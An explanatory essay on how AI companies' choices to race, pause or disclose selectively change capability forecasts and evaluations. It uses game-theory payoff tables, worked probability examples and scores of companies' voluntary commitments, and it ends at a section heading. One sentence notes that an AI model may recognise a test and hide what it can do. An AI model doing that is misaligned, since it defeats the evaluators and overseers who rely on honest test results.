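# How the strategic behaviour of AI developers changes forecasts and evaluations

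## Why forecasts depend on what developers choose to do

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and outsiders learn most of what they know about those models from the companies. Forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability, or judging whether a model is safe, therefore involves guessing how these companies will behave. They may speed up or slow down development, publish their best work or withhold it, and break a promise once it starts to cost them money. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to make those guesses explicit.

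In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, "absent significant efforts to prevent this outcome". This is a conditional forecast, because it applies only if nobody makes such efforts. A year later, that condition seemed less likely to hold. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it reduced growth. If they act on this, Brundage's prediction could fail even if he was right about the technology.

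### The actors

A developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Developers want customers and regulators to trust their models, but their own assurances are not enough. This makes external evaluators useful to them. These are people or bodies outside the company that test its models or examine its practices. Evaluators need access and time, and the developer decides how much of each they get. The documents that companies publish with a new model typically describe external tests lasting from a few days to a few weeks, Brundage writes in Kreps and colleagues. Evaluators can also work inside a company, as in the embedded assessments of November 2026.

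Governments need information to write rules, and developers hold much of it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that regulators who cannot tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax. In return for information, governments can offer a developer rules that also bind its rivals, which no company can arrange alone.

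Forecasters estimate when capabilities will arrive and what policies will achieve. They rarely have inside access, so they work from released models, published test results, laws and speeches. Other people then plan around the estimates, which can change the outcome being forecast. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a state that starts racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it expects its opponent to race may bring about the race it feared. AGI here means AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A confident forecast that a rival will race could plausibly have the same effect among companies.

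### Speed, disclosure and rules

Developers' choices affect a forecast most directly through the speed of development. Extrapolating from past results assumes that developers will keep pushing about as hard as before. They could instead race, developing capabilities as fast as they can, or pace themselves, slowing or pausing development so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for pacing in his essay of 12 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thought that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially. Brundage's prediction, published in September 2025, looked about 27 months ahead. If a delay of one or two years applied to the same milestone, it would lengthen that wait by 44 to 89 per cent, and few technical uncertainties in a short-range forecast are as large.

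Developers' decisions about disclosure affect how past progress looks to forecasters. Brundage recalls that two years before his chapter, companies sometimes held a model for many months before release, but that by 2025 this delay had shrunk. He attributes the change partly to better-organised safety work and partly to competition. Changes in the delay distort the public record. If a developer cuts the time between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to one, its next release comes five months early, and an observer who counts releases sees a burst of progress even though research inside the company has moved at a constant rate. If a developer starts to hold models back, the observer sees a slowdown that is equally illusory.

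Forecasts also depend on how developers respond to rules, both laws and voluntary commitments (public promises that no law enforces). Kreps and colleagues report in the same chapter that the policies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 allow each company to relax its safeguards if others do. Predicting whether one of them will still have a given safeguard in two years therefore partly means predicting what its competitors will do. Developers also try to influence rules before they are adopted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed particular regulations, including some on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. Forecasts of what a bill will achieve have to account for companies' efforts to change it.

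### Cooperative, selective and adversarial conduct

A cooperative developer gives evaluators and policymakers accurate information and access, and keeps its commitments even when they work against its interests. It is like a used-car seller who hands over the full service history, lets the buyer's mechanic inspect the car, and honours a promise to hold it until Friday despite a better offer on Thursday. A selective developer says nothing false but chooses what to show, and keeps commitments only while they serve its interests. It is like a seller who produces the receipt for the new brakes, says nothing about the gearbox, and holds the car only until a better offer arrives.

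A developer is adversarial if it misleads or obstructs evaluators or policymakers when it gains by doing so, like a seller who winds back a car's odometer. Large firms have done this. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until it ended. Competition can also push firms to mislead. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

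These labels describe how a company behaves towards a particular evaluator or policy, so the same company can have different labels in different cases. Business Standard reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI had previously argued against the regulations mentioned above. Knowing one of these facts is little help in predicting the other. Opposing a law also doesn't make a developer adversarial, as long as it does so openly and gives legislators accurate information.

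All of this concerns the developer's strategic behaviour. An AI model may also behave strategically, for instance by recognising a test and hiding what it can do. Kovařík and colleagues mainly study this separate problem, which can arise even when the developer is honest.

### Two developers, two games

In game theory, a game has players, options for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how much a player values each outcome. A player's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff, given the other players' choices. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

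Suppose two developers each have a new model nearly ready. Each can either take care, which might mean another six months of safety tests, or cut corners and release. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them mainly to model states deciding whether to race. Developer 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Developer 2 takes care | Developer 2 cuts corners |
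|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1 cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Developer 2 takes care, Developer 1 gets 3 by taking care and 4 by cutting corners. If Developer 2 cuts corners, Developer 1 gets 0 by taking care and 2 by cutting corners. Developer 1 therefore does better by cutting corners either way, and since the game is symmetric, so does Developer 2. The only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both cut corners and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game at the research organisation RAND in 1950, and its name, the prisoner's dilemma, comes from a story about two suspects under separate interrogation. Neither developer needs to be malicious or mistaken about the danger to end up in this outcome. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* describes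 the AI companies as being in this position, where each may prefer a more cautious industry but none wants to be the only cautious firm.

Now give the same two developers different payoffs, also from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

| Assurance game | Developer 2 takes care | Developer 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 takes care** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer 1 cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

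Developer 1 now does better by taking care if its rival does too (a payoff of 5 rather than 3), but it still does better by cutting corners if its rival cuts them (1 rather than 0). There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers take care and one in which neither does. In each, neither developer gains by switching alone. Writers also call this game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

Which equilibrium the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Askell and colleagues state the rule. Let *p* be the probability that Developer 1 gives to its rival taking care. Taking care is rational if its expected payoff is the higher one. In the assurance game that means 5*p* > 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed one third. In the prisoner's dilemma the condition is 3*p* > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and *p* would have to exceed 2, which no probability can. No amount of trust rescues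 the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet once. (The one-third is only an illustration: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order.)

The games also show why a developer's conduct is hard to interpret. A selective developer keeps its commitments as long as doing so benefits it. In an assurance game with a trusted rival, it therefore takes care, exactly as a cooperative developer would. The two behave differently only when cutting corners becomes advantageous.

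### What moves developers from one game to the other

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that strengthen a developer's incentive to cooperate, by which they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Four correspond to the cells of the table and the fifth to *p*.

| Factor | What changes for a developer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It thinks its rival more likely to take care | Openness about intentions and actions |
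| Shared upside | Care by both pays more | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Care without a careful rival costs less | The same customers |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners against a careful rival pays less | Fines and legal liability |
| Shared downside | Cutting corners by both pays less | Fines and legal liability |

Three of these separate the prisoner's dilemma above from the assurance game: the payoff for mutual care rises from 3 to 5, the payoff for cutting corners alone falls from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both cut corners falls from 2 to 1. Raising the payoff for mutual care is enough by itself to create an assurance game, because 5 beats 4, although *p* must then exceed two thirds for care to be the better choice. Lowering the payoff for cutting corners alone only makes it equal to the payoff for mutual care. Lowering the payoff when both cut corners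 still leaves cutting corners the best choice whatever the other developer does. So a forecaster who hears that developers have become more frightened of a shared disaster should not conclude from that alone that they will slow down. That also depends on whether one reckless company would be enough to cause the disaster.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that seek AGI. If either hurries, both bear the same expected harm, *H*. Let *G* be the gain from arriving first rather than second, and *x* the chance, below one half, that a careful country beats a hurrying one. Hurrying against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which adds (0.5 − *x*)*G* to its expected payoff before *H* is subtracted. If this gain exceeds *H*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if it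 is smaller, they are in an assurance game. For example, if *G* is 8 and *x* is 0.25, the gain from hurrying is 2. If both countries estimate *H* at 1, they both hurry. If they estimate it at 3, mutual care becomes stable, but each would still hurry if its rival did, because it would bear the harm either way.

A revised belief about *H* is enough to move from one of those cases to the other, even if the technology stays the same. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Business Standard reports that Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own, but changed his mind as evidence of their abilities and failures accumulated.

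People disagree about which game the real actors are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states racing towards superintelligence face a trust dilemma, because the race itself threatens the survival of whoever wins. Abraham and colleagues think the game depends on shared perceptions of risk and reward. Both works are about states. For companies, customers, courts and regulators can weaken the temptation to cut corners, but close competition and the desire for early revenue strengthen it. After the September endorsements, Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) explained why the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

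Even if the assurance game is the right model, it gives a reason to be wary of such endorsements. A public promise to take care could raise a rival's *p* above one third. But a developer that secretly plans to cut corners also gains when its rival takes care (3 instead of 1), so it has reason to make the same promise. The rival therefore learns little from a promise alone and more from evidence it can check.

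Repeated interaction encourages companies to take care, because they can reward care in one another and retaliate against carelessness. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble an assurance game, and they therefore expect one-shot examples to tend to be too pessimistic. The effect weakens if AI advances so fast that an early lead decides the outcome, because companies then have no later rounds in which to retaliate. The restraint a forecaster should expect from companies therefore depends partly on how abruptly the forecaster expects AI to improve.

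Their analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they concede may not exist. Firms that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that matters more than the lead, speed is much less valuable and the dilemma weakens. Developers also choose how much care to take, which formal race models capture better than a table with two rows. Finally, a developer may underinvest in safety without meaning to, or it may be unable to tell whether its rival has kept an agreement, in which case it has to choose its best response without seeing what the rival does.

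## Stating the assumption about the developer in a forecast

A question such as "will AI be able to replace a company's software engineers by the end of 2027?" mixes the state of the technology with the choices of the company developing it. A forecaster can separate them by asking three smaller questions. Could the developer build such a model by that date if it pushed as hard as it could? Would it choose to? If it did, could outsiders confirm it? These are questions of feasibility, choice and confirmation. Each matters only if the answer to the one before is yes, so the probabilities multiply:

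P(confirmed) = P(feasible) × P(built | feasible) × P(confirmed | built)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula assumes that outsiders never confirm a capability that doesn't exist. A forecaster who expects developers to exaggerate without being caught needs an extra term for false confirmations.

The three answers often differ. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI pulled a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in autumn 2026 because of alignment failures (it did not reliably behave as OpenAI intended). A correct forecast of what OpenAI could build would have been wrong as a forecast of what it would release. Unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support a story of one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the story fails once the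 company's internal models are included.

A forecast that depends on confirmation also needs to say who must be able to see the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. In a report of 5 November 2026, they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered useful to competitors. METR's researchers could examine that evidence, but readers of their report could not. The forecast "outsiders will confirm it by December" could therefore be true if METR counts as the outsider and false if the public has to see the data.

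### A worked example

The developer's likely conduct enters the calculation through the law of total probability. To find the probability of an event, take its probability under each type of developer, multiply it by the probability that the developer is of that type, and add the results:

P(event) = P(event | cooperative) × P(cooperative) + P(event | selective) × P(selective) + P(event | adversarial) × P(adversarial)

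Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a developer will reach a capability threshold by a fixed date, and whether outsiders will be able to confirm it by then. She thinks the developer is probably cooperative. She also thinks a less cooperative developer is less likely to stop for safety work, and so more likely to reach the threshold in time, but less likely to let anyone verify the result.

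| Type | P(type) | P(reached) for this type | P(confirmed, if reached) | Reached and confirmed | Reached, not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.030 |
| Selective | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.063 |
| All types | 1.0 | 0.55 | | 0.367 | 0.183 |

The figures in the last two columns are multiplied by the probability of the developer's type. For a cooperative developer, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27 in the final column. The column totals give a probability of 0.55 that the developer reaches the threshold, and 0.37 that it does so and outsiders confirm it. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the table could therefore appear to disagree about AI because one published 55 per cent and the other 37 per cent.

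Suppose the date passes and nobody has confirmed anything. The probability of this was 1 − 0.367 = 0.633, which includes a probability of 0.183 that the developer has reached the threshold without confirmation. The forecaster should therefore still think there is a 29 per cent chance that the capability exists (0.183 / 0.633 ≈ 0.29).

That figure depends heavily on her view of the developer. If she were certain of the developer's type, the probability after silence would be 0.09 for a cooperative developer, 0.43 for a selective one and 0.68 for an adversarial one. Averaging these with her original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.25, which is too low because silence is itself some evidence that the developer is less cooperative than she thought.

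The table's column for reaching the threshold combines whether the capability is feasible with whether the developer chooses to build it. To separate them, suppose the forecaster also thinks the capability has a 0.8 probability of being technically feasible by the date, whatever the developer's type. If it is feasible, a cooperative developer builds it with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, a selective one with probability 0.75 and an adversarial one with probability 0.875. The forecaster now has three answers to what looked like one question: 0.80 that the developer would reach the threshold if it went as fast as it could, 0.55 that it will actually reach it, and 0.37 that outsiders will be able to confirm that it has.

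### Conditions inside published forecasts

Published forecasts differ in which of these three questions they answer, and their wording often makes it hard to tell. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, including the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its August 2026 update, the group announced that all its forecasts were now conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible" and admitted that it had previously been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about the issue, and some had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns.

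This makes the AI Futures Project's older forecasts hard to compare with its newer ones. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in August. If a forecaster had been allowing for a slowdown, some of the August change could come from no longer doing so.

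A simplified model in the August update shows where the assumption about developers enters the forecast. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that "uplift minus 1" doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. The five-month doubling time describes companies that were pushing hard. If pacing stretched it to ten months, the same calculation would give early 2030, even if nobody's view of the technology had changed.

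The group changed its condition again three months later, in November. In response to METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer a research staff made up only of AIs to the best human researchers working without AI. A developer that moved a tenth of its researchers from capabilities to safety would arguably violate the August condition, but hardly the November one.

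The same update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The sentence with this range does not repeat the condition, so anyone who quotes only that sentence is likely to leave the condition out. To turn the estimate into an unconditional forecast, a reader has to add an assumption about what developers will do. The middle of the range is 50 per cent. If, for example, there is a 40 per cent chance of a substantial slowdown, which would cut the chance of such AI before 2028 to 10 per cent, the overall probability using that midpoint is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

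Stating the condition also helps to show what forecasters disagree about. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat below 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and notes that dates would move back if companies or governments limited the pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is far more sceptical on grounds of feasibility. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. A pause would not settle this dispute. Better data might, but Naam uses little from Anthropic because, he writes, it has not released the detail that OpenAI has, whereas METR's evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic. Some of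 the disagreement may therefore arise because the companies shared different data with different people.

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. Its best-known AI question is when the first "weakly general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In June 2026 the median prediction was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032, and by 26 July the median had moved to 23 August 2028. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, resolves if someone demonstrates a single system that meets all the criteria, or if its developers make a confident and credible statement that it does. The question resolves to the first date on which the system and its capabilities are publicly described.

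A forecast on this question therefore includes all three parts. If a developer built such a system in January 2028 and described it in January 2029, the right answer would be 2029. A credible announcement by the developer is also enough, though it is weaker evidence than confirmation by outsiders. The answer could come late even if nobody was hiding anything, because the criteria include learning *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, from less than 100 hours of play. A company has little commercial reason to test that, so a capable system might exist for some time before anyone shows that it qualifies. A harder Metaculus question, about the first "general" AI system, also requires a public announcement. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* is a copy of that question. In late July, Metaculus users forecast October 2032 for it.

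The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with strong records, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (a forecaster with an exceptional record) in 2047.

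The 2050 date is also conditional, but on AGI arriving this century rather than on how fast developers go. With an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so an unconditional median would be later than 2050. The calculation is approximate because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly. Panelists presumably made their own allowances for pauses, regulation and commercial failure, and they answered before the September endorsements of a slower pace and METR's report.

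So dates of 2027, 2028 and 2050 can all appear in the same newspaper article without contradicting one another, because they are for different milestones under different conditions. Their average would have no clear meaning.

A conditional forecast can also mislead people who use it to choose a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of some dangerous capability by 2028 if developers slow down, and 30 per cent if they don't. This does not mean that slowing down would make the capability arrive sooner, because developers are more likely to slow down after seeing something alarming, when the capability is already closer. To estimate what a slowdown would achieve, the forecaster must hold the state of the technology fixed and change only the decision. AI systems now match top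 human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they may not help much here yet. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year before the essay, they did significantly worse on conditional questions.

### Why developers' choices move together

Most forecasts are about the whole industry, such as whether any developer will reach the threshold or whether all of them will hold back. The companies' outcomes usually aren't independent, so forecasters usually can't just estimate a probability for each company and multiply.

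Developers see much of the same evidence of danger, face many of the same laws and sell to the same customers. They also respond to each other, as in the assurance game. The events of 2026 look much more like linked choices than separate ones. Four labs endorsed a slower pace in September. If each had independently had a one in ten chance of doing so that month, the chance of all four doing so would have been one in 10,000. Later that month the major developers signed a White House accord that, in Zvi's account, gave them the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how well its base models predict text, proposed them as a measure for pacing and called on other companies to publish theirs. Each of these events gives several companies a shared reason to change course.

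Suppose there are three developers like the invented one, each with a 0.55 chance of reaching the threshold. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one reaches it would be 1 − 0.45³ = 0.91. But the forecaster gave the capability only a 0.8 chance of being feasible, so the chance that any developer reaches the threshold can't exceed 0.8. The 0.91 figure is too high because it treats feasibility as if it were decided separately for each developer.

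Suppose instead that the capability is either feasible for all three developers or for none, but they still choose independently whether to build it. If it is feasible, each builds it with probability 0.55 / 0.8 = 0.6875. The chance that at least one does so is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3125³) = 0.78. If all three always make the same choice, that chance falls to 0.55.

The effect is larger for forecasts of restraint. If the capability is feasible and the three developers choose independently, the chance that none of them builds it is 0.3125³, or 3 per cent. If they always choose alike, it is 31 per cent. A forecaster who assumes independence could therefore dismiss an industry-wide slowdown that is about ten times as likely as they calculated.

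Silence is easy to misread for the same reason. If one of these developers has confirmed nothing by the date, the probability that the capability was feasible falls from 0.80 to 0.68. If three have confirmed nothing and their choices are independent, it falls to 0.39. But if all three withhold results together, perhaps because of a shared security policy, the second and third silences add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.68.

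A forecaster can handle this by starting with the shared event and estimating each developer's behaviour separately under each outcome. Suppose a joint slowdown has a probability of 0.5, and each developer builds a feasible capability with probability 0.95 without the slowdown and 0.425 with it. The average is still 0.6875, but the chance that at least one of the three developers reaches the threshold is now 0.72.

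Developers' choices can also move in opposite directions. If one company pauses, its customers may go to a rival, which then has more money and more reason to press ahead. If two developers each build with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one builds is 0.75 when they decide independently, but 1 when each builds exactly when the other holds back. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how the companies respond to each other before choosing even the sign of the correlation between their choices.

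### Forecasts that change what they predict

Developers also read forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They considered a model repeatedly retrained on data that its earlier predictions have altered. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the data that result from using it. They proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, retraining settles on a stable model if the data do not react too strongly to the predictions.

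The same idea applies to a single published probability. Let *q* be the published probability that a developer will reach the threshold by the date, and let *f*(*q*) be the true probability after publication. The forecast is stable if *f*(*q*) = *q*. Suppose alarming forecasts lead to caution, so that *f*(*q*) = 0.8 − 0.5*q*. A forecaster who ignores this effect publishes 0.8, and the true probability drops to 0.4. If she revises her forecast to 0.4, people relax and the true probability rises to 0.6. Further revisions give 0.5 and 0.55, and eventually settle at about 0.53, the only forecast that remains correct after publication. If readers reacted so strongly that raising the forecast by ten points lowered the true probability by more than ten, each revision would be larger than the last and the forecast would not settle.

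That forecast is partly self-defeating. A self-fulfilling forecast instead pushes the outcome towards the prediction, and more than one prediction may be stable. In the assurance game, for example, a forecast of racing and a forecast of care would each come true if everyone believed it, so we can't tell which is right by studying only the technology and the payoffs.

The clearest candidates for self-fulfilling AI forecasts come from developers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These executives decide how much their companies spend on building it. Their predictions can also attract investors and researchers, and give rivals who believe them a reason to hurry. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster AI has advanced as a result, and the executives may simply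 have been reporting what they saw. But their predictions are partly statements of intent, and a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence about feasibility is likely to count the companies' ambitions twice.

The AI Futures Project's November update could become a self-defeating forecast. In it, Lifland and colleagues predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If developers follow the advice, the predicted system will probably not arrive in 2027. The forecast has reached people with influence over AI policy, but it is too early to say whether it has slowed any developer. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December Dario Amodei had published a second essay on pacing and OpenAI had announced some form of embedded evaluators. However, both companies had been moving in that direction since September, before the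 update was published.

The condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" means that a pause would not make this forecast wrong but would leave it untested, since nobody would find out what 2027 would have looked like without one. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting measurable steps along the way. The AI Futures Project compares *AI 2027* with events in this way, and in August it judged that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. After a slowdown, such a comparison would be informative about the technology only if forecasters had recorded beforehand which measurements they expected at full speed and which under pacing, and then found out from the developers which of the two had taken place.

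## Estimating from its record how far a developer will cooperate

The forecaster in the worked example gave the developer a 60 per cent chance of being cooperative, 30 per cent of being selective and 10 per cent of being adversarial. The best basis for such probabilities is usually how well the developer kept its earlier promises.

To use that record, the forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to guide her estimate. The developer's own promises are the closest match, but there may be only half a dozen of them, while the larger set of promises by all AI companies includes many from firms under different pressures. One compromise is to start with the rate for all AI companies and adjust it using the developer's own record. Suppose AI companies in general kept about half of their comparable promises, and the forecaster gives this rate the weight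 of four cases, two kept and two broken. If her developer kept five promises out of six, her estimate is (2 + 5) / (4 + 6) = 0.7. If she trusted the wider class more and gave it the weight of 20 cases, her estimate would be 0.58.

She also has to decide what counts as keeping a promise. She should write down her criteria, including a deadline and a list of acceptable sources, before she looks at the evidence. Otherwise, scorers can interpret a vague promise to fit what they expected.

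### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

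Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so they finalised some of the rubric after seeing evidence.

The mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent.

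| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
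| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for companies' commitment to securing weights, and this commitment ranks last on both. Their abstract reports an average of 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. Their detailed results give Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies at zero.

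The study also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the reference class. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. A forecaster assessing a leading developer could reasonably start from 74 rather than the average of 53 for all sixteen. On promises about weight security, however, the same six companies averaged only 44 per cent.

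### Conduct and disclosure

These scores depend on what companies chose to publish, so they can be too low or too high. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A developer might guard its weights well but not disclose how, since details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more than they do.

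Scores can be too high for several reasons. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models to watermark. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also excluded leaks and press reports, so misconduct that only journalists had uncovered could not lower a score.

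Some points are also weak evidence that the promise had an effect. Every company reported what its models could do, which is good marketing even without a commitment to the White House.

A forecaster can separate conduct from disclosure with a short formula:

score = P(kept) × P(documented | kept) + P(not kept) × P(credited | not kept)

Suppose one company keeps 80 per cent of its promises and documents 60 per cent of those it keeps, while another keeps 50 per cent and documents 90 per cent of those it keeps. If scorers credit each company with the kept promises it documents and, wrongly, with a tenth of the promises it doesn't keep, the first scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The scores are identical, though the first company is much more reliable. To tell the companies apart, the forecaster needs evidence that they don't control, such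 as court records, accounts from former employees or the findings of external evaluators.

### Seoul and the safety indices

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments, agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also agreed not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

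The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the results in February 2025. According to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a more favourable impression, reporting that 12 companies had published a policy. The two differ partly because they use different criteria, since a company can publish a policy that lacks some of what it promised to include. Neither count shows whether a company would stop when its policy required it to.

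The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June from public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

These grades measure the quality of a company's safety practices, not how reliably it keeps its promises. A company that promised little and did only that would get a poor grade but still be easy to predict. Openness is also a weak guide to a company's other grades. On the Future of Life Institute scorecard, Anthropic has a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. The grades also go out of date quickly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about seven months.

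The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, which is the review's most useful finding for a forecaster. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a durable alternative. Some of the companies gave competition as the reason, so the four retreats are not independent evidence about the companies' character.

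### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

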